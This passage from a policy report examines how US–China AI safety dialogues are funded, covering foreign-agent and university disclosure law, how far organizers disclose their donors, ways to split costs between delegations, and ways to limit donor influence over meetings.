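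Most grants fall between these examples. A ministry may comment on the draft agenda, ask for a briefing afterwards or suggest that the think tank "share the findings with policymakers". Lawyers would disagree about whether these are ordinary grant management or requests. A think tank could reduce the risk by giving the ministry no say over its conclusions or its contacts with officials. Core support also helps, because the ministry isn't paying for any particular message.

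### A private donor lives abroad

The Safe AI Forum, for example, is an American nonprofit with a foreign private donor, Tallinn. He counts as a foreign principal, but neither his money nor his nationality makes the Forum his agent. That would depend on whether the Forum promotes policies in the United States because he asked it to.

In an advisory opinion listed by ICNL, the department decided that an American nonprofit with a foreign donor didn't have to register. Its reasons included that the donor had not significantly influenced the nonprofit's activities, and that no foreign government or party directed those activities or directly benefited from them. This suggests that a donor who funds a group he already agrees with creates less legal risk than one who tells a group what to advocate.

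Sending the money through an American donor-advised fund wouldn't necessarily avoid FARA, which also covers requests made through intermediaries financed mainly from abroad. But a nonprofit that lobbies for a private foreign donor can normally register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act instead. Nobody appears to have suggested that the Forum should register under either law because of Tallinn.

Section 117 applies if a foreign donor gives $250,000 or more directly to an American university for the same kind of work. Whether Berkeley had to report Tallinn's 2023 grant of $631,000 depends on whether the university or a separate charity received it.

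### An organizer carries a proposal to Congress

Suppose that after a meeting in Shanghai, the Chinese partner gives the American organizer a paper proposing a joint system for reporting AI accidents. The partner asks her to deliver it to two senators, and she does. This is the riskiest of the four cases, although no money has changed hands, because she acted on a specific request and put a foreign organization's proposal to American officials in order to change policy. The academic exemption won't cover what she did.

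Her best defense is that she supports the proposal herself and would have promoted it anyway. She could also argue that a system for reporting accidents serves both countries, not predominantly China, though the department's doubts about this exemption weaken that argument. If the partner is a state university or close to a ministry, an investigator might treat the Chinese government as the real principal. She then could not register as a lobbyist instead of as a foreign agent, and Section 951 might apply.

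The organizer has safer ways to get the idea to Congress. She could write her own report explaining both delegations' proposals and her view of them. If a senator's staff ask what the Chinese experts think, she can tell them, since she would be acting at their request. The Chinese side could also send its own paper through its embassy, whose diplomats are exempt from FARA. She could still deliver the paper for her partner if she registered under FARA and attached a statement that she is the partner's agent, but that would probably end her credibility as a neutral organizer.

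She may also not know whether the proposal is her partner's own idea or a "trial balloon" from the Chinese foreign ministry.

### Britain's registration scheme

Britain's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme took effect on 1 July 2025 under the National Security Act 2023. Its general tier requires people to register within 28 days if a foreign power directs them to carry out political influence activities in Britain, such as lobbying ministers or members of Parliament. An "enhanced" tier covers almost all activities directed by governments the Home Office considers a greater threat. This tier initially covered Russia and Iran but not China.

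The general tier applies only to foreign powers, meaning governments, their agencies and ruling parties, and not to private donors or ordinary companies. The private grants behind the IDAIS meeting at the Royal Society in April 2026 would therefore not have required registration. The trigger is also narrower than in FARA, because a foreign power has to direct the activity, and a grant without instructions doesn't count as direction. Under official guidance, a polite request counts only if it is backed by some leverage, such as payment or a threat.

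Britain's registration scheme is stricter than FARA in one respect, because it has no general exemption for academic work. A British professor who lobbied a minister on instructions from a Chinese ministry would have to register, and could face up to two years in prison if she didn't. She would also have to work out whether a Chinese state university counts as a foreign power. If Britain moved the whole Chinese government to the enhanced tier, even a technical workshop held at the direction of a Chinese ministry could require registration.

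The foreign-agent rules would probably not apply to two of the four American cases, the hotel rooms and the private donor. Whether they apply to the other two, the ministry's grant and the proposal to Congress, would depend on who gave the instructions.

### Have the rules stopped any dialogues?

No organizer of a well-known AI dialogue has publicly blamed FARA or Section 117 for a canceled meeting or a change of partner, topic or funder. The established series have continued since Trump's April 2025 order, with meetings in Shanghai, Beijing and London.

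Universities have ended other kinds of partnerships with China. In 2024 Berkeley said it was giving up its share of a joint institute with Tsinghua in Shenzhen, after press reports that it had failed to disclose about $220 million from the city's government. In January 2025 Michigan announced it was ending its joint institute with Shanghai Jiao Tong University, after pressure from the chairman of the House Select Committee on China. Both were large, permanent institutes that trained engineers, and members of Congress objected to the research as well as the disclosures, so they were much bigger targets than a three-day meeting on AI safety.

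The threat of losing federal money seems to deter universities more than reporting requirements do. The United States had about 100 Confucius Institutes, which are Chinese-funded language and culture centers, in 2019 and fewer than five by 2023, according to the Government Accountability Office. By then, Congress had barred universities with Confucius Institutes from receiving some defense funding. The Education Department now treats compliance with Section 117 as a condition of participating in federal student aid, so a reporting mistake could in principle cost a university much more than the dialogue is worth.

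Nonprofits have sometimes resisted the pressure. In June 2018 two Republican chairmen in the House asked the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, whether its work in China required it to register under FARA. The group said it did not, and kept its office in Beijing. But it had the money to hire good lawyers, and many dialogue organizers don't.

The fear may affect individual scientists more than organizations. In a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, published in 2023, 42 percent said they were afraid to conduct research. They were reacting mainly to the Justice Department's China Initiative, which had prosecuted researchers, often for hiding Chinese ties from American funding agencies. FARA and Section 117 were a small part of the initiative, but a scientist frightened by those prosecutions is unlikely to check which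 laws apply before declining an invitation to Shanghai.

It is also hard to separate fear of legal trouble from concern about reputation. An organizer who refuses hotel rooms offered by a Chinese partner may be trying to avoid a disclosure report or criticism from a senator. The University of Texas did not cite reporting rules when it turned down money from the China-United States Exchange Foundation in 2018. Public universities such as Berkeley and Michigan are subject to state public-records laws, so a researcher could request their correspondence about canceled or redesigned events with Chinese partners. Private organizers are not subject to these laws.

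## How organizers disclose their money and divide the costs

No American law requires a private organizer such as the Safe AI Forum to publish its donors' names, so the public mostly learns what organizers and donors choose to reveal. An organizer might publish nothing about its funding, list only the types of donor, such as foundations and companies, or name its donors. It might also say how much each donor gave or which project each gift paid for.

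Suppose the forty-person meeting in the sample budget took place at its full cost of $314,900. A company paid $150,000, a foundation paid $84,900, and a host provided the hotel, venue and meals, worth $80,000. The same foundation also gave the organizer $1 million for other work. Readers would learn very different things at each level of disclosure:

| Level | What the organizer publishes | What a reader can tell about the meeting |
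|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No information on funding | Nothing |
| Types | "Foundations and companies support our work" | Some company may have paid |
| Names | The names of the foundation and the company | Which interests to look into |
| Sums | $1,084,900 from the foundation, $150,000 from the company | The company gave 12 percent of all donations |
| Projects | $150,000 from the company, $84,900 from the foundation and $80,000 in kind from the host, all for this meeting | The company paid for 48 percent of the meeting |

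The sums alone would make the company look like a minor donor, although it paid for nearly half of the meeting. The host would not appear in them because it paid the hotel directly.

Transparify, a project that rated think tanks' openness in the 2010s, used a similar scale. It gave its top rating only to think tanks that disclosed who funded particular projects and how much they gave. Many think tanks instead sort their donors into bands, such as $100,000 to $249,999. The bands show roughly who the largest donors are, but a donor at the top of that band gave two and a half times as much as one at the bottom.

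### What seven organizers publish

The grades below are provisional, because organizers may disclose more in an annual report or on request. "Open" means there is too little evidence for a grade and does not imply secrecy.

| Organizer | Level of its own disclosure | Its wording on independence | Added by donors | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AI Forum | Nothing in its profile on FAR.AI's site | "independent non-profit" | Sums from three donors, some tied to IDAIS | Other donors; what hosts paid |
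| Brookings | Sums, in bands, for the whole institution | "quality, independence, and impact" | $100,000 for the AI dialogue | Who paid for the rest of the dialogue |
| Carnegie Endowment | Sums, in bands, for the whole institution; names for its technology program | "does not take institutional positions on public policy issues" | $100,000 for a dialogue at Carnegie China | Which donors paid for talks on AI |
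| INHR | Open | Open | €115,000 for the session on AI and biology | Other donors; what the Chinese partner paid |
| Concordia AI | Open | "independent social enterprise" | No known sums | Where its income comes from |
| Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue | Names | Describes itself as impartial and independent | Some governments publish their grants | Who paid for its work on AI |
| National Committee on U.S.-China Relations | Names, at least one matched to the AI dialogue without a sum | "nonpartisan" | No known sums | What the China-U.S. Green Fund paid |

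None of the seven clearly shows which project each donor paid for. The profile of the Safe AI Forum on FAR.AI's site describes its mission, events and charitable status but names no donors. The most specific figures come from the donors. The Packard Foundation publishes the amount, year and purpose of each of its grants for IDAIS. Good Ventures, which provides much of Open Philanthropy's money, gives less detail, so readers can't tell how much of its two grants paid for meetings. The Forum also advises other nonprofits, and it is unclear whether it charges them.

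Concordia's income matters because Concordia contributes staff time to dialogues. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile *Kwan Yee Ng* describes a senior program manager at Concordia whose job includes managing its Track II dialogues on AI and its work with the United Nations. Whoever pays her salary helps fund those dialogues, even if another organization's donors pay for the hotel.

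Organizers also mean different things by "independent". *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* announced that the Forum had become an independent nonprofit, meaning that it had separated from its fiscal sponsor. The announcement didn't show whether the Forum was independent of its donors. Brookings uses the word to describe the quality of its research, and Concordia seems to use it to distance itself from the Chinese state. A statement like Carnegie's, that the institution takes no position, reassures readers that no donor bought an official Carnegie opinion, but it doesn't explain why Carnegie chose one subject for a dialogue over another.

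### Policies on refusing money

Some organizations state publicly which kinds of money they won't accept. None of those below runs a major US–China dialogue, but dialogue organizers could adopt their policies.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank that works on new technologies, refuses money from political parties and does not accept "primary funding from governments or corporations". The policy doesn't define "primary". If it means more than half of CFG's income, a single company could provide 49 percent. CFG lists a government funder, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, among the supporters of particular programs. This is consistent with the policy, though some readers might take the policy to rule out all government money.

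CFG is unusually frank about its main donor. Its co-founder, the Dutch technology entrepreneur Steven Schuurman, provided part of its seed funding through his Dreamery Foundation. CFG discloses that the foundation has backed pro-climate and pro-European political parties. Under the standard that Guest and colleagues recommend for dialogues, a foundation is "non-partisan" if people don't strongly associate it with a party, or with a hawkish or dovish view of the countries taking part. Dreamery might well fail this test in Europe. But a Chinese participant in an AI dialogue probably wouldn't care about Dutch party politics, so whether a donor counts as partisan depends on the audience.

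The Collective Intelligence Project, an American nonprofit that runs experiments on involving the public in AI development, has a stricter policy. It takes only charitable donations, and currently accepts no money from commercial partnerships or contracts. It does work with AI laboratories and governments, so a laboratory could contribute engineers or free access to its models without breaking the policy. A rule against corporate money also doesn't exclude donations from people who made their fortunes through companies, such as Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn.

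The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the AI industry, likewise doesn't currently take money from corporate donors. Both organizations use the word "currently", which is honest but lets them change their policies later. Their policies would be stronger if they promised to announce any change before accepting corporate money.

Epoch AI, a research organization that measures progress in AI, takes the opposite approach. Its *Support us* page explains that most of Epoch's money comes from grants and donations, but that it also does contract work for AI companies such as Google, for government agencies and for an electricity research institute. Epoch argues that this work can serve its mission of improving public understanding of AI.

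In November 2024 Epoch released FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test for AI systems, without revealing that OpenAI had paid for it. The public found out that December, when OpenAI announced its new model's score. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems said they hadn't known, and a co-founder of Epoch apologized and explained that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. Guest and colleagues similarly advise dialogue facilitators to disclose their own motives, because participants who discover them later lose trust. An organizer should therefore refuse any grant that it would have to hide from participants.

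### What outsiders can piece together

An organizer's Form 990 shows its total income and how much of it came from government grants. The return can also suggest whether the organizer depends on a few donors. Charities that rely on donations generally have to show broad public support over five years. In that calculation, they can count each private donor's gifts only up to 2 percent of total support, and they must report the excess.

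Suppose an organizer received $5 million over five years, including $3 million from one private foundation. Only $100,000 of the foundation's money would count as public support, and the return would show an excess of $2.9 million. A reader would know that the organizer depends on large donors, but not whether there is one or several. If the same $3 million had come from a donor-advised fund at a community foundation, all of it would generally count as public support, because the community foundation is a public charity. An organizer with one rich supporter could therefore appear on its return to have many small ones.

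Donors' tax returns are often more useful. A private foundation must list every grant with the recipient's name, the purpose and the sum. Public charities must name American organizations to which they give more than $5,000, but the public version of their return lists grants to foreign organizations only by region. Some European funders, including Norway and the European Union, publish databases of grants by recipient, which would be a good place to look for the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's income.

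These records can appear more than a year after the meetings they cover. A charity whose financial year is the calendar year can get an extension to file its return until mid-November of the following year. If the Safe AI Forum uses the calendar year, its return covering the April 2026 meeting in London may not appear until November 2027.

Critics also use these records. In *AI Claims Political Neutrality*, an article in the conservative Daily Signal, Lucas traced the donors of nonprofits that AI companies work with on elections, including the Collective Intelligence Project. He argued that left-leaning money undermined claims of neutrality. But he also found that one group received 2024 grants of $35,144 from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, and $25,000 from the free-market Atlas Network, which suggests that its donors were more politically mixed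 than the headline implied. Organizers that publish their full donor lists can at least explain them before others do.

No filing reliably reveals the person behind a donor-advised fund, but organizers can disclose more themselves. CFG's list of supporters names the LAD Climate Fund as the source of a gift made through DAFgiving360, a large provider of these accounts. But it also lists the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages accounts for many donors, without indicating whether one of them recommended the gift.

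Most in-kind support also goes undisclosed. Charities leave donated services and the free use of buildings out of the income on their returns, although those with audited accounts may have to report the value on another schedule. Outsiders also can't see the unwritten terms of a gift, such as a donor's expectation of taking part in the talks.

### Dividing the bill between the two sides

If each delegation pays its own way, neither has to accept the other's money. If fifteen of the forty guests in the sample budget came from the United States, fifteen from China and ten from nearby countries, flights, rooms and meals would cost the American and Chinese delegations $105,000 each. The other guests' travel, the interpreters, staff and briefings would cost another $104,900, which neither delegation has an obvious duty to pay. Whoever covers that last third also employs the people who write the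 agenda and send the invitations, so one side can control the meeting even when the two delegations' travel bills are equal.

A more serious problem is that the two sides raise money differently. American organizers can raise money from private foundations, while a Chinese professor usually depends on a public university, a ministry or a company that needs the government's goodwill. Western philanthropists often can't or won't fund Chinese experts directly, and Chinese philanthropists have little to gain from paying for sensitive talks with Americans. If each side pays its own way, a privately funded American delegation may meet a Chinese one that depends on state money. Participants on both sides might accept this, but a U.S. senator could describe the meeting as half-funded by Beijing.

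The two delegations may also fly in different classes, since Chinese public institutions generally reserve business class for senior people. If the fifteen Chinese guests flew economy at $1,500 each, their side's bill would fall by half, to $52,500. The American donors might then offer to upgrade them, which would defeat the purpose of the arrangement. Independent scientists from poorer countries would be worse off, because they might find nobody to pay for them.

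Scientific academies have long used a compromise in which visitors pay for their travel and the host pays local costs. The American and Soviet academies of sciences exchanged researchers on roughly these terms during the Cold War. The costs balance over time if meetings alternate between countries, and each side spends most of its money at home.

This arrangement seems to suit IDAIS and the National Committee's dialogue. Both have met in China with local partners, though neither has published how it split the costs. The arrangement gives the host influence over who attends, as the much larger Chinese delegation in Beijing in 2025 suggests. It also fails when meetings stop alternating between countries. If visa problems or political pressure kept Chinese experts out of the United States for several years, the Chinese side would have to host every time, and the Americans would become increasingly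 indebted to it.

### Choosing the donors

Founders Pledge recommends coalitions of funders to reduce fears of undue influence. A coalition also makes a dialogue less likely to end when one funder withdraws. The Pacific Forum's nuclear talks with Chinese experts depended on American government money until the Trump administration withdrew it in 2019. The talks resumed five years later, with support from a grant that Founders Pledge had advised on. A second large donor in 2019 might have prevented the gap.

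FAR.AI makes a similar argument about research in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, connecting its "diverse funding base" with its independence. But counting donors can be misleading. One standard measure squares each donor's share of the total, adds the squares and divides 1 by the sum. Four equal donors score 4, while one donor who provides nearly everything gives a score close to 1. The Safe AI Forum's three known donors score 2.7. Tallinn and Moskovitz now sometimes fund projects together, and if they count as a single donor, the score drops to 1.4. Undisclosed donors would change both figures, but the calculation shows why it matters whether donors decide separately.

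More donors also mean more applications, reports and deadlines for a small staff, and a pool of donors needs somebody to manage it. The AI Safety Fund, one such pool, originally had an outside administrator, the Meridian Institute. After Meridian closed in 2025, the developers' own industry association took over, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The fund still exists, but the companies are no longer separate from the people who handle the grants. An organizer that relies on a similar pool should agree in advance on a replacement administrator.

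Founders Pledge would ideally also like the money to come from a country with no stake in the outcome. Such a donor would be most useful for the third of the sample budget that belongs to neither delegation. It could pay the interpreters and staff while each side paid for its own travelers, so no party would cover much more than a third of the budget.

Few donors count as neutral, but some organizers offer a neutral office instead. The AI Governance Exchange, a group seeking donations on the public funding website Manifund, argues that its base in Singapore makes it independent of the American and Chinese governments and able to arrange talks that neither could arrange itself. This could reassure participants about legal pressure and access, but an office in Singapore can still be funded by donors in California.

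Neutrality also depends on rival countries still believing in it. After Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia declared that it no longer considered the country neutral and rejected it as an intermediary. Beijing could reach the same view of Switzerland or Singapore if either joined American restrictions on AI chips. For now, Singapore probably comes closest to being a neutral government that pays for such meetings, although it also wants AI companies to invest there.

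### Limiting what donors control

Core support should make it harder for a donor to choose the subjects. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, sets out this principle in *Transparency and Governance*. It classes its primary corporate funding as unrestricted charitable contributions so that companies don't gain undue influence over its agenda or programs.

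The same nonprofit shows the limits of this protection. Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google and DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft supported it from the start with grants over several years. No single program depends on a particular company's approval, but the staff know which companies helped to pay their salaries. Losing a large core grant could also close the organization, whereas losing a project grant might cancel only one meeting. Core support protects an organizer best when the donor commits to it for years. CFG's seed funding covers its basic costs for five years, which gives it much more freedom to turn down a bad offer than a twelve-month grant would.

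Core support also makes disclosure harder, but an organizer could at least divide the core money it spends on a dialogue among its core funders, in proportion to what each gave. If one foundation provides 60 percent of the core budget and the organizer spends $100,000 of that budget on a dialogue, it could report the foundation's share as $60,000. This accounting convention would not trace where the foundation's dollars went, but readers would learn much more from it than from a list of names.

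An organizer that has to accept project grants can ask for a written agreement that bars funders from choosing topics or guests, editing the statement or attending the sessions. The agreement costs almost nothing, and the organizer can show it to a worried participant or to a lawyer who suspects the funder gave instructions. Few grant contracts are public, so it is unclear whether any of the main AI dialogues has such an agreement.

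Funders have some reason to object to being barred from attending. A donor who can't see the discussion will struggle to judge its quality, and may know as much about AI as the invited guests. But participants might speak more freely when the people who fund their laboratories aren't in the room. The organizer could instead invite an outside evaluator, trusted by both delegations, to attend and report to the donors on the quality of the discussion without attributing any remarks.

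The agreement should also let the organizer name the donor and the sum, which would prevent a repeat of Epoch's problem with OpenAI. But it can't stop an organizer from guessing what the donor would like, or make the donor renew the grant. A small nonprofit is also unlikely to sue one of its few supporters for breaking the agreement. A clause requiring a year's notice before funding ends would probably protect the organizer more, by giving it time to look for another donor after a disagreement.
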